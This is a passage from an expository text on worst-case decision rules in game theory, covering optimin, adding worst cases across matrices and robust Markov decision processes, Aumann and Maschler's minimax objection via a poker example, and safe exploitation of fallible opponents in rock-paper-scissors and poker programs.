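Ismail sums up the assumption behind step 2 as a rule that players should not harm themselves in order to harm others. In the game with the empty threat, the criterion selects the agreement on row 1 and column 1, which has values of 5 and 2 because neither player gains by switching. If step 2 allowed every possible switch, the criterion would select the maximin strategies. It already does so in two-player zero-sum games, because any switch that hurts one player benefits the other.

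No player can profit by switching from an equilibrium, so its value to each player is its payoff to that player. If the criterion does not select an equilibrium, it selects some agreement with higher values. An agreement never pays less than its value. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) uses these facts to prove that for every equilibrium, some optimin agreement pays each player at least as much, even if the opponent makes a profitable switch.

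Ismail's main example shows how large the difference can be. The table gives only the row player's payoffs because the game is symmetric, with the column player's left, centre and right corresponding to the row player's top, middle and bottom. For example, the column player gets 210 at middle and right, the same as the row player gets at bottom and centre.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Row minimum |
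|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 105 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 210 | 5 | 0 |

Every row has a minimum of 0, so the maximin rule does not favour any single action. The only equilibrium is bottom and right, which pays each player 5. If the players agree on top and left, the column player can gain only by switching to centre, which still leaves the row player with 100. The same holds with the roles reversed. No other agreement between single actions has a value above 100 for either player, so the criterion selects top and left.

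The guarantee of 100 depends on what the column player expects. Switching from left to right hurts the column player only if the row player plays top. A column player who suspects that the row player will switch to middle for the extra 5 expects 210 from right, and if the column player does play right, a row player who kept the agreement gets 0. The criterion covers what an opponent might do to a player who keeps the agreement, but not the possibility that the opponent expects the player to break it.

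Optimin can also change with the payoffs when the equilibrium does not. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus a bonus r for the player who named it and minus r for the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, however small r is, because a player always gains by naming a number just below the opponent's. Suppose both agree on 100. When r = 2, the only profitable switch is to 99, which leaves the other player with 97, far more than the 2 they would get in equilibrium. When r = 50, a player can profit by switching to any number down to 51, which would leave the other with 1, so agreeing on 2 is better.

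Optimin doesn't always lead to cooperation. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who stays silent gets 0 if the other makes the profitable switch to confessing, so optimin selects mutual confession, as maximin and equilibrium do. Unlike maximin, optimin also requires the row player to know the column player's payoffs in order to exclude a column. If column 3 in the game with the empty threat were really worth 3 to the column player instead of 0, it would be their best response to row 1, and a row player who had dismissed it would get nothing.

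## Adding worst cases across several matrices or stages

The payoff of a decision is often a sum of parts, each with its own payoff matrix, as when a firm sells one product in two regions, a negotiator settles several issues in one agreement, or a plan runs for many periods. Adding the worst cases of the parts always gives a valid guarantee for the total, but this guarantee can be far below the true worst case and can lead the row player to choose the wrong row.

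### The sum of the row minima

Suppose that two matrices A and B have the same rows and columns, with entries a(i, j) and b(i, j). The row player chooses one row for both, the column player chooses one column for both, and the row player receives the sum of the two entries. For every row i,

minⱼ [a(i, j) + b(i, j)] ≥ minⱼ a(i, j) + minⱼ b(i, j).

In any column j, a(i, j) is at least the lowest entry of row i in A, and b(i, j) is at least the lowest entry of row i in B. So in every column, including the one where the sum a(i, j) + b(i, j) is lowest, that sum is at least the sum of the two minima. The same proof works for any number of matrices, and for mixed strategies if expected payoffs replace the entries.

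The two sides are equal exactly when some column is worst for row i in both matrices. Row 1 in the next example has no such column.

| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right | Sum, left | Sum, right | Sum of row minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the row minima gives 0 for row 1 and 2 for row 2, so the shortcut selects row 2. But row 1 yields a total of 4 whatever the column player does, and row 2 yields only 2. Row 1 gets 0 in A when the column player chooses right and 0 in B when the column player chooses left. The column player makes one choice for both matrices, so these two worst cases cannot occur together.

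The shortcut values row 2 correctly and undervalues row 1 by 4. In general, it undervalues rows whose bad results fall in different columns, because it ignores how a good result in one matrix makes up for a poor result in another. The error grows with the number of matrices. With 50 copies of A and 50 of B, row 1 yields 200 and row 2 yields 100, but the sum of row 1's minima is still 0.

### When adding is right

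The column player can now choose a column in each matrix separately, so each pair of choices becomes a column of the full game. If the matrices stand for two regions, this describes a rival that sets its prices region by region. A rival that charges one national price has to use the same column in both.

| | Left in both | Left in A, right in B | Right in A, left in B | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
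| Row 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Row 1's minimum is now 0, so row 2 is the maximin choice. Adding the minima gives the exact worst case here because the column player can choose j to minimise a(i, j) and, independently, k to minimise b(i, k).

Many opponents can respond separately to each matrix only within limits. Suppose a firm operates in ten regions and earns 4 in each, or 0 in any region that a rival attacks. The worst cases across the regions add up to 0. But if the rival can attack only two regions, the firm is sure to earn at least 32, so it should prefer this plan to a safe one that earns 1 in every region.

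If both players can choose separately in each matrix, the value of the whole game is the sum of the two values, since each player can use an optimal mix for each one. If only the column player must make one choice for both matrices, the value is at least that sum, and if only the row player must, it is at most that sum. If both must, the value may be higher or lower than the sum. In the example above, A and B each have a value of 1, but the summed matrix has a value of 4.

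Adding worst cases is also right when only one of the matrices counts and the column player knows which one. Suppose a fair coin selects A or B and the row player chooses without seeing the result. If the column player doesn't see it either, row 1 has an expected payoff of 2 in both columns and row 2 has 1. If the column player does see it, they can answer row 1 with right in A and left in B, so row 1 yields 0, while row 2 still yields 1. Each row's guarantee is then the average of its minima in the two matrices, weighted by the matrices' probabilities.

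The column player may have only partial information about which matrix the coin selected. Suppose a spy's report is right with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. A column player who trusts the report reduces row 1's expected payoff to 4(1 − q), since row 1 pays 4 when the report is wrong and 0 when it is right. Row 1 is still better than row 2 as long as q is below 3/4. The row player therefore does not need to be certain that the matrix is secret, but does need some idea of how accurate the opponent's information is.

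### Decisions in stages

The same question arises in planning under uncertainty. A Markov decision process models a decision made in stages. At each stage the system is in one of several states, and the decision maker picks an action and receives a reward. The system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy has a high expected total reward, where rewards are discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each later stage.

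In a robust Markov decision process, the decision maker knows only that the true probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case total. Nature acts as the column player and picks the probabilities from that set. The set might include all probabilities within a margin of error of estimates from past data. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the worst-case guarantee has at least a 95% chance of holding.

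Planners usually solve such problems backwards, with an equation that gives the value v(s) of being in state s:

v(s) = maxₐ min over P of Σ P(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

Here s′ runs over the possible next states, r is the reward, and P is any plausible distribution of the next state after action a in state s. The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, so it adds worst cases. It gives the true guarantee if the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, which means that nature can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair independently. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed in 2005 that such problems always have an optimal policy that uses one fixed action in each state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) starts from this result.

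The name "rectangular" describes the shape of the set of possible probabilities. If two unknown probabilities can each take any value from 0 to 1 independently, the possible pairs fill a square, but if the two are always equal, the pairs form only its diagonal. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that links between probabilities arise naturally, for example when several transition probabilities depend on one unknown parameter.

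Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a small example of what the planner loses by ignoring a link between states. The example has two states with two actions each, and only the first reward counts. The same unknown probability p applies in both states. The table shows the expected rewards at the two extreme values of p.

| | p = 0 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action A | 1 | 0 |
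| State 1, action B | −1 | −1 |
| State 2, action A | 0 | 0 |
| State 2, action B | −1 | 1 |

Action A has the higher minimum in each state, so a planner who works state by state always chooses A. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, this policy has an expected reward of (1 − p)/2, which is 0 when p = 1. A policy with a better worst case is to choose A in state 1 and toss a fair coin between A and B in state 2. Its expected reward is 1 − p in state 1 and p − 1/2 in state 2, so the average is 1/4 for every p. As with row 1 in the earlier example, the effects offset each other, because raising p lowers the reward in state 1 and raises it by the same amount in state 2.

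The coin toss makes sense only because the process might have started in state 1. A decision maker who knows that it starts in state 2 should choose A, since tossing the coin would risk an expected reward of −1/2. So no policy is best for every starting point. Grand-Clément proves that for convex uncertainty sets (those that contain every average of their members), such a policy exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. This weaker condition lets nature choose separately for each state, but not for each action within a state.

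He also proves that the s-rectangular version of the equation above gives the right guarantee for all rewards, starting points and discount factors if and only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular once all such averages are added. The proof uses an intermediate condition that, whatever the rewards are, one choice of probabilities must be the worst in every state at once. This is the condition for equality in the sum of row minima, applied to states instead of matrices.

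### What nature can see

An assumption about which probabilities are possible can also be an assumption about what nature knows when it chooses them. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has a start state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the decision maker doesn't know which is which. Either way, the process then returns to the start state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a decision maker who knew the right action would collect a total discounted reward of 4.74. The amount that a decision maker who doesn't know it can guarantee depends on what nature knows when it chooses the probabilities.

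| When nature decides which action is the good one | Best policy | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|
| At each visit, after seeing the action | Any | 0 |
| At each visit, before seeing the action | Toss a fair coin every time | 2.37 |
| Once, before the start | Toss a coin the first time, then stay with whichever action is good | 4.29 |

If nature moves after the action, either action can lead to the bad state, even though the decision maker knows that one of them is always good. This is the (s, a)-rectangular worst case. If nature instead chooses once for each visit, before the action, one action is good on that visit, and tossing a coin gives the decision maker an even chance of choosing it. If nature has to make one choice for all visits, the first result shows which action is good, so only the first reward is in doubt.

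The last row of the table also depends on nature having to pick one of the two extremes. If nature may instead make each action lead to the good state half the time, there is nothing to learn, and the guarantee falls to 2.37 even if nature can never change its choice. This is why the theorems about s-rectangular sets require convexity.

Grand-Clément shows that the pattern is general. When nature chooses at every stage after seeing the current state, or the state and the action, any uncertainty set gives the same guarantee as the smallest s-rectangular or (s, a)-rectangular set that contains it. Assuming rectangularity therefore has the same effect across stages as an informed column player has in the game with the coin. The two assumptions are equally reasonable if an opponent, such as a competitor or an enemy, can react at each stage. They are much less reasonable for a fixed but unknown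 quantity, such as how often a type of machine breaks down, because a planner who makes them gives up the benefit of learning its value.

### Relaxing rectangularity

Planners often assume rectangularity anyway because it makes the problem solvable. Without it, even finding the worst case of one given policy can be very hard. Grand-Clément describes a process in which only one state gives a reward, so nature keeps the process away from that state for as long as possible. With suitable limits on nature's choices, the reward reaches its theoretical minimum only if there is a route that visits every state exactly once and returns to the start. Nobody expects a fast general method for deciding whether a network has such a route.

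Moving from (s, a)-rectangular to s-rectangular sets is the mildest relaxation. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that it makes the guarantee less conservative but harder to compute. The computation is harder partly because the decision maker may now need to randomise, so each state requires solving a small matrix game instead of simply comparing actions.

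Another approach builds all the transition probabilities from a few unknown distributions called factors. Each state and action has its own known mixture of the factors, and nature chooses each factor separately. The resulting set is called r-rectangular, and it usually links many states. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, however, these links don't help the decision maker. The worst choice of each factor leads towards states of low value. That choice is the same wherever the process is now, so the guarantee is the same as for an (s, a)-rectangular set.

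If the reward depends on the next state, the link matters again, even with a single factor. Grand-Clément's example has two states, and the probability of moving to the first is the same unknown number at every stage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule guarantees −3.33. A policy can guarantee −2.66 by following this rule for two stages, then using the state it saw at the second stage to guess which state is more likely and sticking to that guess.

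*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* covers problems where the aim is a high long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. The backward equation typically fails for non-rectangular sets, and a policy that ignores the past may not be optimal. A planner can avoid these difficulties by using the rectangular version, which still gives a valid guarantee. As in the small matrices, however, the resulting policy may be the wrong one, and the guarantee may be far too low.

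### Aumann and Maschler's objection

In the examples so far, nature or an opponent gains from information. The decision maker also learns as a plan unfolds, and can recompute the worst case each time. Aumann and Maschler's *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* used this to question the usual view of games with several moves. On that view, players should write the game as a matrix of complete plans, find the optimal mix, and carry it out move by move with the right probabilities at each point. Aumann and Maschler accepted that the minimax solution is satisfactory for a game that is simply a matrix, but gave examples that they believed cast doubt on using it this way in games with several moves.

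A simplified poker game restates their argument. It comes from Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*. The column player receives a high or a low card with equal chances and looks at it. They may drop, which gives both players 0, or raise by one or two units. The row player can't see the card, and after a raise may drop and lose 1, or call. After a raise of two units the row player's payoffs are:

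| | High card | Low card | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Call | −3 | 2 | −3 |

By the maximin rule, the row player should drop after a raise. Randomising doesn't help, since any chance of calling increases the average loss against a high card. But in the optimal plan for the whole game, the row player drops with probability 2/3 and calls with probability 1/3. If the column player raises only with a high card, this plan loses an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3 after a raise, compared with 1 for dropping. So the plan with the best guarantee before the deal has a worse guarantee after a raise than dropping does.

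The calculation before the deal shows why the row player's plan includes calling. For each probability of calling, the column player picks, with each card, the action that is worst for the row player.

| Chance of calling | High card | Low card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 (column player raises) | −1 |
| 1/3 | −5/3 | 0 (raising and dropping are equally good) | −5/6 |
| 1/2 | −2 | 0 (column player drops) | −1 |
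| 1 | −3 | 0 (column player drops) | −3/2 |

A row player who always drops invites a raise with every low card and loses 1 on every hand. Calling a third of the time makes such bluffs worthless, and the average loss falls to 5/6. (The plan also has to deal with raises of one unit. The row player calls those between half and two-thirds of the time, which is enough to remove any gain from them.)

Each average in the table is a sum of worst cases, one for each card, weighted by the card's probability. The worst cases can be added because the column player knows the card and can respond to it. Ponssard's *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1974) finds the row player's plan with a linear program whose unknowns include one such worst case for each thing the opponent might know. The paper also has a version of the game in which only a third of the cards are high. The optimal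 reply to a raise of two units is the same, but the average loss is now only 5/9, while a row player who always drops still loses 1.

The loss of 5/3 after a raise does not contradict the guarantee of −5/6. An opponent who raises only with a high card drops every low card, so the row player gets 0 on half of the hands and the average over all hands is still −5/6. The maximin calculation after the raise omits the hands the opponent drops. The player who wants to overrule the spinner has a similar problem, but that player's new information is their own draw, which reveals nothing about the opponent. A raise does reveal something, and it is reasonable to take it into account, but applying the maximin rule at that point goes too far because it assumes the worst possible card.

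### The equilibrium reading

Ponssard's explanation is that an optimal plan has two properties before the deal, and only the first holds at every later point. The plan is a best response to the opponent's optimal plan, and it guarantees the value of the game against every plan. In the optimal plan the column player raises two units with every high card and with two-thirds of the low ones, so a raise means a high card with probability 3/5. Calling then has an expected payoff of −3 × 3/5 + 2 × 2/5 = −1, the same as dropping, so the plan's mix of the two is still a best response. The guarantee no longer holds after the raise, as the figure of 5/3 shows.

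In general, an optimal plan is still a best reply to the opponent's optimal plan at every point that play can reach. An earlier version of *E-Bayesian Solutions* explains that if a different choice did better at such a point, making that choice would raise the expected payoff of the whole plan, so the plan would not have been optimal. Ponssard concluded that the minimax principle belongs to games in matrix form, and that in most games with several moves an optimal plan is better understood as part of an equilibrium. The exception is games such as chess, in which both players see every earlier move and the guarantee also holds at every point.

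The equilibrium reading has the same weakness as the best-response argument for maximin, since dropping after every raise would do equally well against this opponent. The row player has reason to call because the column player would raise more often with low cards if they expected the row player always to drop. So the row player needs to settle on a plan before the deal and keep to it, or at least be expected to. For a single hand against a stranger, this reason is as weak as the danger of being found out was in the general case for maximin.

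The article started a short dispute in *Management Science*. P. T. Taylor replied in 1972 with "Resolution of a Paradox", a note subtitled as a rehabilitation of minimax. Davis's "Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle" (1974) presented Aumann and Maschler's examples as a challenge to matters that had long seemed settled. Maschler and Aumann answered both critics in the same issue with "Response to Taylor's 'Resolution of a Paradox'" (1974). Any defence of the plan has to start from the arithmetic above. A player who commits to the plan loses at most 5/6 on average, while a player who recomputes the worst case after each raise, and whose opponent knows it, loses 1.

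### Learning before choosing

The conflict can also arise without an opponent who holds cards. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes someone who has to predict whether an event will happen and loses 1 if wrong. The event has a probability of 2/3. Before predicting, the person sees a signal that is either 0 or 1, but knows nothing about how it relates to the event.

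Before the signal arrives, the best plan is to ignore it and predict that the event will happen. This is wrong a third of the time, however the signal and the event are related. If the signal is 0, the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best guarantee comes from tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time. The same is true if the signal is 1. The person therefore knows in advance that, whichever signal they see, they will abandon their plan for a choice with a worse guarantee.

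Grünwald and Halpern explain this with two games against a bookie who picks the probabilities from the allowed set. In the first game the bookie picks before the signal appears, and ignoring the signal is right both before and after it. In the second the bookie picks after seeing the signal, and tossing the coin is right both before and after. The person seems inconsistent only because they calculate for the first game before the signal and for the second game after it. In the second game the signal may help the bookie more than the person, who can end up worse off for having it.

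The signal can also be informative if the bookie has to choose early. In another of their examples, modified slightly to give round numbers, the bookie chooses between two distributions. Signal 0 appears 90% of the time under the first and 10% of the time under the second, and the event happens 82% of the time under both. After signal 0, the event has a probability of 0.9 under the first distribution and 0.1 under the second. If the bookie chose before seeing the signal, signal 0 is strong evidence for the first distribution, and always predicting the event is wrong only 18% of the time. If the bookie can choose after seeing the signal, the signal is useless as evidence and the person can do no better than toss a coin.

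The two games agree if the set of distributions is rectangular, a condition that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced in its general form in 2003. A rectangular set contains every combination of allowed probabilities for the signals with allowed probabilities for the event after each signal. The worst case before the signal is then a weighted sum of the worst cases after each signal, as in the s-rectangular decision process. Grünwald and Halpern prove that in this case every choice that is best after the signal is also best as part of a plan made beforehand. The reverse also holds if every signal has a positive probability under every distribution in the set.

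The poker game fails this test. The column player can raise on every hand or raise only on high cards, but cannot do both, because only half the cards are high. If both were possible, a row player who called a third of the time would lose 5/3 on every hand, and always dropping would be the right plan from the start.

A player can always restore consistency by enlarging the set until it is rectangular, but the enlarged set may contain distributions the player knows to be false. In the prediction problem, it would include one in which the event never happens, although the player knows it happens two-thirds of the time. Using the larger set would raise the guaranteed error rate from 1/3 to 1/2.

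## Opponents who make mistakes

A hostile column player may still play badly. According to Zhang and Morsky, people may be unable to randomise properly, choose the wrong move by accident, fail to understand the game, or care about something other than the payoffs. The maximin strategy keeps its guarantee against such an opponent, but another strategy could often earn more.

### What the guarantee gives up

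In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the only maximin strategy is to play each action a third of the time. It averages 0 against every opponent, including one who always plays rock, against whom paper would earn 1 every round. In the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the maximin mix averages 1.5 against a column player who always chooses left, although row 1 would earn 3.

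A maximin strategy that is not an equaliser profits from some mistakes. In Luce and Raiffa's five-row matrix, row 3 earns 4 against column 2, the column player's minimax choice, and 5 against every other column. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on game-playing algorithms, notes that equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game can win if the opponent errs. But row 3 is not chosen to exploit any particular mistake. Against column 3 it earns 5, while row 2 earns 8.

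### Trading part of the guarantee for a gain

A row player who expects a particular mistake can act on that belief within limits. Hodges and Lehmann's compromise of 1952, which came up earlier for uncertain states of nature, works equally well against an opponent. Let b₁, …, bₙ be the probabilities that the row player expects the opponent to give the columns, v the value of the game, and e the amount of guarantee the row player will give up. The rule is then the linear program for the maximin mix, but with a fixed guarantee and a new quantity to maximise:

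- maximise b₁E₁ + … + bₙEₙ, where Eⱼ is the mix's expected payoff against column j,
- subject to Eⱼ ≥ v − e for every column j.

In the two-row matrix, suppose the row player is sure that the column player will choose left. If p is the probability of row 1, the program maximises 1 + 2p subject to 2 − 2p ≥ 1.5 − e. The largest p that satisfies the constraint is 1/4 + e/2, which gives a payoff of 1.5 + e against left and 1.5 − e against right. Each extra unit of payoff against left lowers the guaranteed payoff by one unit, until e = 1.5, when the row player always chooses row 1.

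If the row player assigns left a probability of only b, the expected payoff is 1.5 + (2b − 1)e. For any b above 1/2 this rises with e, so the row player uses the whole allowance. A belief of 0.51 leads to the same strategy as a belief of 0.99, so the size of the allowance has to depend on how reliable the belief is.

The one-for-one rate comes from the column player's minimax strategy. Every mix of the two rows earns 1.5 against an even mix of left and right, so any gain against left means an equal loss against right. If the 3 in the matrix becomes 5, the minimax strategy chooses left only a third of the time, and the row player gains two units against left for each unit of guarantee given up. With two columns, the row player gives up the least guarantee per unit of gain when the opponent overuses an action that a good opponent seldom uses.

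In rock-paper-scissors the rate changes along the way. The table shows the best strategies for someone who expects rock.

| Guarantee | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff against rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| −1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the 1/3 probability on scissors to paper lowers a player's guaranteed payoff by 1/3 and raises the expected payoff against rock by 2/3. Moving the remaining probability from rock to paper lowers the guarantee by another 2/3 but adds only 1/3 against rock, so a player can get most of the benefit of exploiting rock without always playing paper.

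*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes an equivalent method, the restricted Nash response. The player chooses a probability r and assumes that the opponent follows the predicted strategy with that probability and otherwise plays the best response to the player's own mix. The best strategy under this assumption also solves Hodges and Lehmann's program for some floor. If the prediction is rock, the best strategy is the first row of the table for r below 1/3, the second for r between 1/3 and 2/3, and the third for r above 2/3.

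Some opponents make mistakes that the row player cannot exploit. A quantal opponent chooses better actions more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. Suppose a quantal column player in the two-row matrix picks either column with equal chances when they are equally good. If the row player raises p above 1/4, left becomes the worse column, the column player chooses it less than half the time, and the row player earns less than 1.5. Lowering p below 1/4 also earns the row player less than 1.5, so the maximin mix is the best strategy against this player too.

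In other games, a player can gain from a quantal opponent's mistakes, but the strategy that does so can be risky. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) tested several methods on random zero-sum games. Strategies from the quantal version of equilibrium were highly exploitable, meaning their guaranteed payoff was far below the value of the game. A restricted response to the quantal opponent was much less exploitable.

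### Varying the allowance in repeated play

A fixed allowance is dangerous if the players meet many times. Someone who plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds loses 1/3 a round, for as long as the match lasts, to an opponent who notices and plays scissors. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, let the allowance depend on results. They call a strategy ε-safe if its guarantee is at most ε below the value, and their method repeats four steps:

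1. Among the ε-safe strategies, play the one that looks best against the current model of the opponent.
2. See what the opponent did, and update the model.
3. Work out the expected payoff of the chosen mix against the opponent's action, subtract the value of the game, and add the result to ε.
4. Add a small extra amount to ε, which shrinks from round to round.

If the model predicts well, ε grows and the player can soon follow the model completely. If it predicts badly, ε shrinks and the player moves back towards the maximin strategy. The player's expected total can fall short of what the maximin strategy guarantees by at most the sum of the extra amounts in step 4. McCracken and Bowling used an extra amount of 1/t in round t of rock-paper-scissors, which adds up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds.

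One test used 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents, and one program that played at random. Every program played every other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The random program, which plays the maximin strategy, came 20th out of 25. The winner, Iocaine Powder, gained an average of about 0.17 points a round.

When McCracken and Bowling added their safeguard to one program at a time, 15 of the 24 scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. Most of the improvement came from smaller losses. RussRocker4, a middling program, lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 points without the safeguard and by 14 with it. Its winning margin over a weak program, Knucklehead, stayed at about 477. In matches that a program was already winning, the safeguard reduced the margin by about 4.5 points on average, though in one pairing it fell from 803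 to 279. The strongest programs gained almost nothing because they seldom lost. McCracken and Bowling compare the method to insurance, which suits a player who does not know how good the opponents will be.

They also tried Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that divides probability between the model's advice and random play according to how each has done so far. Hedge also helped the weak programs, but it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones.

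*Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a blog post by a hobbyist who wrote programs to play the game, reports similar results. The writer's best programs won 60–65% of their matches and the top programs overall won closer to 80%, while a random program would win about half on average.

### Gifts

In rock-paper-scissors, a player cannot try to exploit an opponent without risking a loss. Any strategy other than the even mix could lose on average in that round, and playing the even mix in earlier rounds earns nothing on average to cover the loss. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm at first conjectured that exploitation carries this risk in every game, but they disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

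The exceptions are games in which the opponent can play a "gift", a strategy that is not a best response to some maximin strategy of the player. Column 3 of the five-row matrix is a gift, because row 3 earns 5 against it instead of 4. Rock-paper-scissors and the two-row matrix have no gifts, because the maximin mix earns the same against every opposing strategy.

The row player can save the gains from an opponent's mistakes and risk them later. The allowance k starts at 0. In each round, the row player chooses a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v − k, where v is the value of the game. After the round, k changes by the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's action minus v.

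1. The payoff is at least v − k, so the new allowance is at least 0.
2. The allowance after T rounds is the total payoff minus Tv, because each round adds its payoff minus v.
3. The total is therefore at least Tv, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the row player in the five-row matrix correctly expects column 3 in every round. In round 1 they play row 3 and earn 5, which gives them an allowance of 1. In round 2 they therefore need a guarantee of only 3. Of the strategies that guarantee 3, the one that earns the most against column 3 plays row 2 with probability 13/16 and row 4 with probability 3/16. It earns 6.875 and raises the allowance to 3.875. In round 3 they play row 2 with probability close to 1, and from round 4 on they can play it every time.

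Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in when they use the allowance. Always playing row 2 could earn 4 less per round than the value, so a more patient player switches to it only once the allowance reaches 4. The most patient player waits until the allowance covers that possible shortfall in every remaining round. The table gives expected totals over ten rounds.

| Strategy | Total if the opponent always plays column 3 | Guaranteed total |
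|---|---|---|
| Row 3 throughout | 50 | 40 |
| Row 2 once the allowance covers all remaining rounds | 56 | 40 |
| Row 2 once the allowance covers one round | 68 | 40 |
| Spend the allowance as soon as possible | 75.8 | 40 |
| Row 2 throughout | 80 | 0 |

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their algorithms in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Those that used their expected gains from the opponent's mistakes to play riskier strategies did significantly better than a player who only chose the most suitable equilibrium strategy each time. Against strong opponents who adapted, all the safe algorithms did better than playing the best response to a model of the opponent.

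The saved amount must be an expected payoff, because actual winnings include luck. Suppose someone plays the even mix in rock-paper-scissors and, after a win, risks the point by playing paper. An opponent who knows this will answer with scissors. The first round averages 0, but the player wins it a third of the time and then loses 1 in the second round. The player's expected total over the two rounds is therefore 1/3 below the value of the game.

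### Plans that return gifts

In a game with several moves, a maximin plan can fail to exploit a mistake the opponent has already made. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) explain in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* that the usual linear program only finds a plan that guarantees the value of the game. After a mistake, the player may have more than one way to reach that value, and the program does not favor the better one.

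Their example is matching pennies on Christmas morning. Bob hides a penny, Alice guesses heads or tails, and she wins the penny if she is right. Before she guesses, Bob may also give her a penny, though he has no reason to. The value of the game to Alice is half a penny. The game theory program Gambit computed a plan in which Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift and always says heads if she does. The plan guarantees her an average of at least half a penny, because the gift alone gives her a penny. But if Bob gives her the gift and hides tails, she ends with only that penny, while guessing at random would give her a penny and a half on average.

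Game theorists have refined the idea of equilibrium to exclude such plans. Many refinements rule out simpler cases, such as a player who could take 1 after a mistake but takes 0, and still allow Alice's plan, but Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes it. A proper equilibrium is the limit of strategies in which players make every possible mistake with a tiny probability, and make mistakes that lose more payoff much less often than those that lose less. Under this refinement, Alice treats the gift as a slip by an otherwise careful Bob, who would take advantage of any bias in her guess, so she guesses at random.

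Melvin Dresher's procedure finds the proper strategies for a matrix. It starts with the maximin strategies and finds the opponent's mistakes, which are the columns that give the row player more than the value against at least one of those strategies. It then selects the strategies whose smallest gain from these mistakes is largest. If several remain, it repeats the process with the mistakes whose gains still vary among them. In the five-row matrix, the row player can give row 4 any probability w up to 1/3 and still guarantee 4. The gains over the value are then 1 + 11w from column 1, 1 − 3w from column 3 and 1 + 20w from column 4. The smallest is 1 − 3w, which is largest at w = 0, so the procedure selects row 3.

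A row player who has reason to expect column 1 should choose w = 1/3 instead. This earns 8.67 against column 1, compared with 5 for row 3, and still guarantees 4. It also solves Hodges and Lehmann's program with e = 0, since no strategy that keeps the full guarantee can use the other rows.

Applying Dresher's procedure to a game with many moves would require writing out a huge matrix of complete plans. Miltersen and Sørensen instead work directly with the game tree and solve a series of linear programs. The number of programs is at most the number of positions and moves in the tree, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree.

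Their method also gives advice in games where both players see every move. Suppose a player can steer the game into one of two positions. A careful opponent loses nothing in either, but an opponent who makes a mistake loses 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If the player always chose the second, the opponent could prepare for that position alone. In the proper equilibrium, the player chooses the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so an opponent who overlooks either position loses 2/3 on average. In tic-tac-toe, the proper equilibrium opens in the centre with probability only 1/13.

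All these strategies assume an opponent who tries to avoid mistakes. They do not adjust to one who keeps making the same mistake. Adjusting would require a model of that opponent.

### Poker programs

Poker has been the main testing ground for these ideas because the two-player game is close to zero-sum, has hidden cards, and gives people many chances to err. Libratus, a program that tried to play as close to equilibrium as possible, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Professionals study equilibrium strategies but sometimes depart from them to exploit an opponent, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* describes.

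The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve exactly. Programmers therefore shrink the game, for example by grouping similar hands, solve the smaller version and translate the result back (Johanson 2016). The resulting strategy guarantees somewhat less than the value of the game. Programmers have usually judged such strategies by this shortfall, called exploitability. But Trevor Davis (2015) points out that exploitability doesn't account for how likely the worst case is and often predicts head-to-head results poorly. A strategy with a weakness that only a perfect opponent could find may beat ordinary opponents by more than a safer strategy would.

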